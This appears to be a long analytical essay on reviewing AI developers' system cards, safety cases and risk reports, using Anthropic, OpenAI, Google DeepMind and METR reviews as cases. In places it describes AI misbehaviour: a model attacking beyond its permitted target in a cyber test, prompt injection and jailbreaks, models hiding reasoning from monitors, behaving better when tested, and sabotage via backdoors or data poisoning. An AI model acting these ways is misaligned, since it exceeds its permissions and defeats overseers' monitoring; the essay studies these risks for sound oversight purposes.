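A reviewer will find it harder to check how the results support the conclusion. In the November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, no report that teams produced with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that experts are still essential. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without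 Mythos 5.2. A reviewer needs to know how Anthropic weighs the low feasibility scores against the rising time estimates. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

A reviewer can identify Anthropic's release decision more easily than the rule behind it. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about CB-2 and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It could instead have treated the model as if it had reached CB-2, as a precaution. Anthropic does not explain in its summary why it decided against this, and the contents list has an entry for the process of assessing risk but none for the decision to release. The documented reasoning ends with an expert judgement that an outsider can find reasonable but cannot reproduce.

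### Following a claim about prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most robust model yet against such attacks. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of attacks in third-party content that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent.

This is an unusually definite result, and a reviewer can work out what it might mean in use. If an attacker makes n attempts and each has the same independent chance of failing, all of them fail with probability pⁿ. For 100 attempts,

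0.9623¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02 and 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81.

The improvement is large, but there is still a 19 per cent chance that at least one attack succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who finds a weakness will use it again, so the true chance could be much lower or higher.

A reviewer can also check where the attacks came from. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red evaluations in these tests. A model could learn to resist GPT-Red's typical attacks without becoming equally resistant to attacks by people. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful help, OpenAI addresses this problem by taking half of the fixed set of prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. It doesn't mention a similar separation for its internal prompt-injection tests, though the earlier GPT-5.6 card,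 which introduced those tests, may explain more. The tests OpenAI ran with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, deserve more weight because not all the attacks were OpenAI's own.

Comparisons with older models need similar care. OpenAI says its fixed jailbreak prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so those models would score badly even if Astra were only slightly better. The figures for older models may also come from later versions than those OpenAI launched. OpenAI has also retired two prompt-injection tests from earlier cards because recent models do so well on them, which is reasonable but prevents reviewers from comparing those results from one card to the next.

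The link to a decision is weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. But the contents of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list the tracked areas as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so prompt injection has no threshold of its own. Neither the summary of the Astra card nor the account of the internal tests gives a minimum score for release or mentions alternatives such as asking the user to confirm more of the agent's actions.

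The use of the model also changed after the tests. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that reads email and web pages all day may encounter far more attacks than one that handles a person's occasional requests. A reviewer would want results for dots themselves, just as the safety analysis of MCAS needed repeating when Boeing extended the system to low speeds. New versions raise the same issue. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported both November models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in testing, which led the company to adjust when they refuse high-risk requests.

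OpenAI made a more striking claim outside the card, in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The announcement describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. A reviewer needs the number of trials to interpret the zero, because a model that breaks the rule 3 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without doing so. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The correction was right, but people who had read only the announcement would have missed it.

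### How the two claims score

These marks apply only to the two claims, and another reviewer might reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Condition | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 | OpenAI: Astra is its most robust model against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| The author commits to definite claims | **Partly.** The threshold has a definition, but no stated result would show that a model had crossed it. | **Yes.** A repeat of the test could contradict 99.79 per cent. |
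| An outsider can reconstruct the decision and its reasons | **Partly.** Anthropic links the judgement to its choice of safeguards, but not to a rule for weighing the evidence. | **No.** The result has no stated minimum and no clear role in the decision to release. |
| Each claim leads to its evidence | **Partly.** Reviewers could find and criticise the tests, but not the unpublished data behind them. | **Partly.** The figure leads to a named set of tests, but a reader needs an earlier card to learn how they work. |
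| Objections go on record and get an answer | **No.** The objections are on a forum, separate from the card. | **No.** The change log records corrections, but no objections to this claim. |
| An unanswered objection can hold up the decision | **No.** The outside review came after the release. | **No.** OpenAI published the card on the day of the release. |

OpenAI scores higher for definiteness partly because counting successful attacks is much simpler than judging whether a model can replace a rare expert. A numerical threshold for CB-2 could give false confidence if it left out the ability that mattered. Anthropic could still describe the kinds of results that would change its conclusion, such as experts rating several plans as feasible.

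The change logs come closest to a record of findings. OpenAI's log includes a correction to health results from tests the company had set up wrongly, and a note that it had removed a chart to avoid confusion. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and a day later removed a quotation that had come from another model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 had the wrong model's name on figures in three sections until the company corrected them two days after publication. These corrections show why a reviewer should check which version a result belongs to. But the entries describe what changed without giving the original objection or who raised it, and a reader cannot tell which objections the company rejected.

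Anthropic's alignment chapter includes Claude's review of the company's assessment. This review might catch mistakes, but it is not independent, because Anthropic trained Claude. The company used outside assessors for other subjects. METR tested whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. The LessWrong reviewers' strongest complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside assessment of the CB-2 claim, which depends heavily on judgement.

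Some internal checks at AI companies can stop work. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before it uses Astra-class models internally, and it paused computing jobs that did not meet its new safeguards. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, after pausing it until new safety and security requirements were in place. These examples involve OpenAI's own requirements, not an objection from an outside reader.

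### Why developers leave things out

The danger of misuse is the best reason for omitting details of biological tests. A full record of where a model's advice succeeded and failed could help somebody build a weapon, and publishing the questions would let future models learn the answers. These risks justify withholding transcripts, protocols and test items from the public but not from a vetted reviewer, and they hardly apply to the number of experts or the reasons for trusting their judgement. Redaction is better than silent omission because the reader knows that something is missing. Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document on catastrophic risk, in redacted form with a section on the scope of the redactions.

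Developers also want to protect trade secrets. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, design, training data or computing power. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the June release of Mythos 5, lists much the same items as undisclosed. A competitor could learn a lot from these details. But aerospace companies have trade secrets too, and the FAA can ask to see the detailed documents behind a short summary without making them public. Much of what a reviewer needs is less sensitive than the model's design. For example, knowing whether the same attacker produced both the training data and the test would help a competitor very little, and OpenAI already discloses this for jailbreaks.

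Lack of time is harder to solve. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. Covington and colleagues wanted reviewers of a spacecraft design to have the final documents for 30 days, nearly half of that interval. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months. At that pace, reviewers would have finished after the next model was out. Developers can reply that a new version often differs little from the last and that waiting does harm, including to people who would use a better model to find security flaws or develop medicines. Reviewing only the differences would save time if the earlier review had been thorough. SecureBio, an outside assessor, has reported on a recent Anthropic risk report, but the LessWrong reviewers found that Anthropic had disclosed no similar assessment of the CB-2 claim for Mythos 5.1. Reviewers of later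 versions could have built on such an assessment.

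## Reviewing an AI developer's safety case or risk report

In the September system cards, test results were easier to find than the reasoning that connected them to the decision to release. Safety cases and risk reports are meant to set out that reasoning. The author states a conclusion about risk and argues for it, so a reviewer can challenge the argument as well as the data.

One outside team reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case almost entirely from what the company had published. METR, another outside group, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with the help of unpublished material and, at least once, interviews with staff.

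### Claims, argument and evidence

Safety engineers often divide a safety case into claims, argument and evidence (CAE). A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the aircraft will stay within two metres of the centreline at night". Evidence is a test result, a record or a calculation. The argument is the reason the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to justify a larger claim. The author starts with one claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller ones until evidence can settle each one.

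The developers of the three-camera landing system might support the claim about the centreline by arguing that each neural network estimates the aircraft's position to within a metre in the dark. Their evidence could be a test on 10,000 night-time images. They also need a reason to think that networks that succeed on those images will succeed on a real runway. This reason is called a side warrant in CAE, and it is easy to leave out because it seems obvious to the author.

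A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Here is an invented example of each:

| What the defeater attacks | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | On a night landing in March, the aircraft drifted three metres from the centreline. |
| The evidence | The developers had already used 2,000 of the test images for training. |
| The step between them | All the images came from a simulator that does not reproduce glare from wet tarmac. |

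The landing in March shows that the claim is false, so the developers must change the system or make a weaker claim. On their own, the reused images and the missing glare would only leave the claim unproven, and better tests might support it.

A reviewer can also write a counter-case, which is a complete argument for the opposite conclusion. For the landing system, the reviewer might argue that glare would mislead all three networks in the same direction, because the developers trained them on similar images, and that the aircraft would leave the runway without an alert. The counter-case shows how defeaters that might look minor in a list, such as the glare and the similar training images, could combine to cause an accident.

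Someone can always think of another doubt, so reviewers need a rule for when to stop. In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, a case is good enough when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. People will still disagree about which doubts are credible, but under this rule they at least have to argue about whether a doubt could change the conclusion.

### Leveson's objection

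In 2011 Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, because this would change both what evidence they look for and how they interpret it.

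The Nimrod's assessors, who assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", fit this description well. But developers can have the same bias without writing a safety case, and Boeing's four-second assumption about pilots may be an example. Publishing a safety case at least lets readers challenge such an assumption.

The usual reply to Leveson is to accept the point and have a reviewer try to prove the system unsafe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* starts from the same concern, that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a developer's argument about its own system. A reviewer who has to produce defeaters and counter-cases succeeds by finding faults.

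This reply is good but incomplete. A reviewer usually starts from the author's way of dividing up the problem, and may spend months testing the author's claims without asking what the author forgot. The review also comes late, when the reviewer can only object to a finished safety case, whereas engineers who look for hazards during design can still change the design.

### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

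In its 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

The argument has two branches. They concern stealth, meaning the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness, meaning the model's knowledge of what it is and of the setting it operates in. In outline:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and enough situational awareness.
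2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or lacks enough situational awareness.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows, so a reviewer who disputes the conclusion has to challenge one of them. Google DeepMind supported the second with tests on stand-in tasks. The first is a theory about how harm happens, and the company cited other people's work and its own threat analysis to support it. If the theory is wrong, even perfect test results do not show that the model cannot cause severe harm.

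The word "or" means that either inability would be enough, but this provides little backup if the same problem could spoil both sets of tests, for example if the testers failed to get the model's best performance in either. Barrett and colleagues list this use of "or" among the argument's departures from CAE, along with missing side warrants and unresolved defeaters.

### How the outside team worked

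The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft near the end. The review had seven parts:

1. The team read about safety cases, CAE and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each member read the safety case alone and noted concerns.
3. The team examined its scope, its purpose and the decision it supported, and checked its structure and logic.
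4. They built their own model of the system.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the AI could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
6. They weighed the evidence and, in parallel, looked for objections to the theory behind the argument.
7. They brainstormed counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

Two members checked the logic by each going through every step of one branch, then criticising each other's work. They attached each resulting defeater to the part of the argument it affected.

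Working out how the AI could cause harm was the team's best protection against simply following Google DeepMind's view of the problem. In some of the routes to harm they found, a current model might weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model might then exploit the weakness. The team also pointed out that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any scheming. Google DeepMind's claim did not cover this risk, but a reader who took the safety case as proof that the model was safe would need to know about it.

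### What the team found

Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere it had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide what counts. The team needed a more specific definition and chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The missing definition affects the team's most striking objection. Google DeepMind argued that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In response, the team cited two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty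 code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the team's own $1 billion threshold. If severe harm means significant harm to humanity, perhaps neither accident qualifies. Whether the theory holds could therefore depend on a definition of severe harm that Google DeepMind did not give.

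Google DeepMind could also reply that these were accidents, whereas scheming is deliberate. This weakens the comparison, but it still partly holds because a misaligned model could make a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake. That would take some stealth, but not obviously as much as the most capable humans have.

The team found little other support for the claim about human oversight. Google DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the team found no formal threat model, worked example or case study. Google DeepMind came closest in a short paragraph, where it stated that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. It cited two works as expert consensus for the claim that a model needs at least "basic" situational awareness. The team thought these works showed at most that situational awareness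 comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that "basic" was the right minimum.

Two members also tried to measure how strongly the test results supported the claims. One standard way to do this is to compare how probable a result would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

strength of evidence = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

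Suppose a model without much stealth would fail all the stealth tests with probability 0.95, and a stealthy model would fail them with probability only 0.05. The ratio of the two probabilities is 19, so a reader who began with even odds should now be 95 per cent confident that the model lacks much stealth. But if testers often fail to get a model's best performance, the stealthy model's probability of failing might be 0.38. The ratio then falls to 2.5 and the confidence to 71 per cent. These numbers are invented, and in real tests nobody knows how likely a stealthy model is to fail. The two members found the exercise useful because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they could not use its outputs directly.

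### What the team did not have

Much of the review involved identifying missing information. The team could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on Search, Android and Chrome. The scope matters because a faulty change to Android could affect far more people than one to a research prototype.

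The team also lacked the records that usually support a safety case, such as a list of hazards, estimates of risk and the safety requirements that follow from them. Google DeepMind may have had these and not published them. The company did not explain how rigorous the case needed to be for the risk involved. The team estimated this itself with a method from the car industry, which considers how severe a harm would be, how exposed people are to it and whether anyone could control it. They concluded that the system probably required a highly rigorous case.

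Another gap in the safety case is that its argument may stop holding as models improve. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the corresponding danger level. But situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the company is working to improve abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. The team wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and Boeing's analysis of MCAS needed a similar condition.

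None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous. The team praised the clear main claim, the thoughtful tests and the company's decision to publish them, and considered the safety case unusually explicit for a public justification of a model release. That clarity also made the safety case easier to criticise. The counter-examples work only because Google DeepMind wrote down that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

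### METR's five reviews of Anthropic

METR could ask for some of what Barrett and colleagues lacked. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it published five sets of findings on Anthropic's reports:

| Published | Anthropic's conclusion | What METR worked from | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low risk of sabotage. | Complete and redacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews | Agreed, with three significant issues remaining |
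| March 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 pose a very low risk of catastrophe. | The unredacted report and other materials | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 poses a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. | The report and unpublished material, some of it from an earlier review | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models up to mid-July poses a low risk. | Only the internal version of the August report | Agreed, but questioned the method |
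| November 2026 | Automated research by the same models poses a low risk. | A private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time, perhaps because Anthropic was right. But nobody has yet seen how this kind of review works when the reviewer thinks the risk is high and a release depends on the reviewer's conclusion. The problems METR found during its reviews are more informative than its agreement.

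*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for reports that company policy might later require. It covers nine routes by which a model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models or distorting decisions in governments. It also makes three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

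METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades the information and reasoning behind each claim as sufficient, as having a problem that does not affect the main conclusion, or as having a critical problem. METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims, mostly agreed with the other two, and found no critical problems.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, but had not said how complex the tasks had to be. METR thought the model might not need to write down a simple misaligned thought and could instead act on something like an instinct, so a person monitoring its written reasoning would see nothing unusual. METR still considered this unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

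METR also questioned steps in the argument that seem reasonable at first. For example, Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that one can infer almost nothing about how well a model does hard tasks from how easily it is tricked. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which results would have changed the conclusion.

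Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR also said its questions helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make the model's written reasoning harder to monitor. A reviewer with only the published report could not have found this miscommunication.

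### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR worried that the model might recognise when people were testing it and behave better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there could be more.

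Anthropic revised this report too. METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately and recommended that readers use its review of the earlier version, because that review covered the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the later review, readers would not have known what Anthropic got wrong before outsiders intervened. METR did the same in May.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers part of Anthropic's February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the lack of detailed answer options. It also cited its own earlier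 research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

METR then found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 20 people had to say whether the model could do a researcher's job, and that 19 said no and one left the question blank. Reporting 20 negative answers instead of 19 makes little statistical difference. Even if all 20 had said no, and even if they were a random sample, the upper end of the usual 95 per cent range for the share who would say yes is

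1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14 per cent,

compared with 15 per cent for 19 answers. The small sample is a bigger problem than the mistake.

But a claim that a model can't do something differs from an opinion poll, because one good counter-example refutes it. The person who left the answer blank might have been the only one who got the model to do the job. A reviewer would want to ask that person what happened, but couldn't tell from the summary that there was such a person.

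METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but not whether it could greatly speed up research before then, which might also be dangerous.

METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. In the March review, too, METR said that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

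This is a reasonable way to judge whether a released model is dangerous. But somebody deciding whether to release it would have had only the inadequate evidence. A few uneventful weeks, like the Nimrod's 30 years in service, are also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. The lack of any public report of automated research is stronger evidence, at least about the model's ability, because many people were using it and had reasons to announce a success.

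### The August 2026 report and Claude's review of it

Anthropic organised the misalignment section of its August report around eight numbered claims. It mainly covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company had not released. The claims deal with whether the models could act covertly, whether they have harmful tendencies that Anthropic does not know about, and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

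The numbering lets a reviewer examine how the claims fit together. Claim 3, that a severe, unknown misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely", rests on four smaller claims. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion if they are independent. If a reader starts with even odds of misalignment and each claim divides the odds by three, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 per cent. But if all four claims depend on the same tests, they may amount to only one reason, which would leave the probability at 25 per cent. A reviewer should ask how far the four claims depend on the same tests.

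Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the more cautious rating. But the eight claims then do not fully explain the rating, so a reviewer would want to know which part of the argument the incidents had weakened.

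The section also contains a review by Claude. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its code, internal documents and Slack channels, and told it to look for anything that the draft had distorted, left out or redacted without good reason. The review took 24 minutes. Claude noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and then called the section candid and largely faithful. The Next Web describes three criticisms:

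- One part was more reassuring than the full record justified.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted all of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, although the company could have published a less specific account.

Claude also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

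The review is not independent. The section also argues that Claude models are unlikely to be secretly misaligned, and if that were wrong, the Claude model reviewing it might be misaligned too, so its statement that the section is largely faithful adds little support. Its criticisms are more useful because somebody can check them without trusting Claude. For example, Anthropic's records should show whether the data mechanism failed repeatedly. The review also shows how quickly a program can compare a draft with a large collection of internal records, and an outside reviewer with the same access could use another company's model to do this.

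Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented on their draft, but did not change their conclusions. A review like this can test the reasoning in a report, but it cannot compare the report with the company's records, as Claude did.

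### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had far more material for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review was part of a larger project that also produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which a later section covers. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

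The disagreement is about whether AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with the rate before AI assistance. Anthropic's policy uses that doubling to define its threshold. Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

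METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that the best estimate is 1.97, and that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, a figure invented for this example. The threshold is then only

(2 − 1.97) / 0.3 = 0.1

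standard deviations above the estimate, so there is about a 46 per cent chance that the true value exceeds two. If the estimate is more likely to be too high, the chance is smaller, but the answer is still far from certain. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been Anthropic's best guess, but public readers could easily have taken it for a measurement that was safely below the threshold.

Anthropic could fairly say that it had no good reason to declare a threshold crossed when its central estimate was below it, but whether that is right depends on what the threshold is for. If crossing it means that the danger has arrived, a best estimate is a sensible basis for the decision. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, a substantial chance of having crossed it may be enough, because a warning is useful only if it comes before people are sure. A company could settle this beforehand by stating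 how confident it must be that a model is below the threshold. If a threshold counts as uncrossed until somebody proves otherwise, AI reviewers have to prove that it has been crossed, much as the NASA engineers who worried about Columbia had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues could not have found this problem from a public document, because the public sentence is clear and consistent with the central estimate. It omits the company's own doubt, and METR could see that omission only by comparing the two versions.

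### When the authors do not know what is missing

Even the private version of a report contains only what its authors know and choose to include. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought the August report was moderately good news overall, provided Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it. METR had to make a similar assumption in 2025. It said it had taken many of Anthropic's answers to be in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

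Important evidence can be missing from a risk report even when the developer is honest. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so the company's usual monitoring could not reveal the problem. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

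Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk when it wrote its February report. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. A reviewer could have checked every claim in the report against its evidence and still missed the gap, because neither the claims nor the evidence mentioned the platforms.

A reviewer who was trying to prove the system unsafe might have had a better chance. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking for a model of the whole system and of the setting in which people use it. Following that advice, a reviewer could have asked Anthropic for a list of every route by which a person could reach a model, with a recent record of the filters working on each one. The company would have had no such record for the feedback platforms, and if it had left them off the list, a reviewer who knew that developers pay contractors to converse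 with their models could have asked why.

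## Attaching review comments to structured AI documentation

METR publishes its objections to Anthropic's risk reports as separate documents, so a reader has to find the review and match each objection to a passage by hand. Engineers had a similar problem when their designs moved from documents to databases, where a reviewer may have no page to mark. In several industries, they now store comments separately and link each one to an exact location in the design. A sidecar review layer would store comments on AI documentation in the same way.

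### When the design is no longer a document

In model-based engineering, a team keeps its requirements, components, calculations and tests as linked entries in a shared database, and generates documents from it only when needed. For the three-camera landing system, the rule that two estimates must agree within 1.0 metre would be a single entry. If an engineer changed it to 1.5 metres, a program could list every calculation and test that depended on the old value.

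In *Transforming Systems Engineering Reviews*, Nolder and Noguchi (2022) of the Aerospace Corporation describe how this could change the reviews of large government programmes. At present the contractor freezes the design some weeks before the review, then prepares and rehearses slides and presents them over several days. Reviewers see the data at the meeting or shortly before it. Nolder and Noguchi would instead let reviewers into the engineers' working model throughout development and notify them automatically of changes. There would be no big meeting, and a project would pass a milestone when its dashboard of success criteria was "all green".

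Reviewers would gain time, and could follow a link from a requirement to its test instead of searching through separate files. Two specialists who commented on the same requirement from different perspectives would also find out about each other.

But reviewers might lose a fixed version to review. Freezing a design is inconvenient, but it ensures that everyone has read the same version. Boeing's last documented safety analysis of MCAS covered Revision C of the requirements, while the FAA certified Revision E. A model that changes every day makes that kind of mismatch more likely. Nolder and Noguchi's plan includes exported snapshots, which would solve the problem if each approval were tied to a specific snapshot.

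The dashboard is more worrying because it covers only the criteria that somebody thought of, while a reviewer at a meeting can at least ask about something that isn't on the slides. Nobody had considered what the aircraft should do when two pairs of cameras agree and the third does not, so the dashboard could have shown every criterion as met with that case missing.

Nolder and Noguchi expect reviews to become deeper and more efficient but had not measured either effect. This is common in model-based engineering, where a 2021 literature review by Kaitlin Henderson and Alejandro Salado found that very little of the evidence for benefits came from measurement.

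In 2014 Lionel Briand and colleagues reported a controlled experiment in which people checked design models against safety requirements. Some had the whole model, while others had only the part that trace links connected to the requirement. Those with only the linked part needed less effort and made more correct decisions. This is good evidence for trace links, but both groups used a model, so a well-linked document might have helped just as much.

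### How builders and security assessors reattached their comments

Architects, structural engineers and plumbers often use different software to work on the same three-dimensional model of a building. A reviewer who noticed a pipe running through a beam used to send a screenshot, and the recipient had to hunt for the place. The Building Information Modelling (BIM) Collaboration Format, a standard from the industry body buildingSMART, solves this with a small separate file that contains the reviewer's comment, its status, the position of the viewer's camera and the identifiers of the beam and the pipe. The recipient opens the file in a different program and sees the same view, and nobody has to send or alter the building model.

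A record of a review can also omit the comments. The National Academies' *Digital Model–Based Project Development and Delivery* (2025), a guide for US transport agencies, lists 23 fields for documenting a review. They distinguish between the people who resolve disputed comments, correct the design, verify the corrections, certify the result and audit the paperwork. No AI developer's change log separates roles this finely. But only four fields are compulsory: who produced the design, when they sent it, who reviewed it and when the reviewer finished. An agency could complete these four even if the reviewer had read nothing. None of the 23 fields holds the comment or its exact location, so an agency would have to keep those elsewhere.

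Computer security has a closer precedent. The US standards institute NIST publishes the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of linked file formats. An organisation uses one file to describe how its system meets each security requirement. An assessor records observations and findings in another file, which refers back to the first and gives every finding its own identifier. A further file tracks what the organisation is doing about the problems.

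Security assessors using OSCAL can work from a standard catalogue in which "AC-2" always means managing user accounts. Assessors of different systems can therefore attach findings to the same requirement. AI developers have no comparable catalogue of safety claims, so each would have to number its own.

### The parts of a sidecar review layer

A layer for AI documentation could work as follows:

1. The developer gives each claim, test result and model version a permanent identifier. A claim that moves from page 60 to page 75 keeps its identifier. A claim that changes its meaning gets a new one, with a link to the old.
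2. The reviewer points to an exact place in a particular version of the document.
3. The reviewer writes a comment and labels its type and severity. A wrong number and a missing reason should be different types, so that nobody files a request for reasons among the typing errors.
4. The developer answers, and gives a reason if the answer is no.
5. The comment has a status, such as open, answered, corrected but unchecked, closed or disputed. Following Covington and colleagues' stricter rule for design reviews, the developer cannot close it without the reviewer's agreement.
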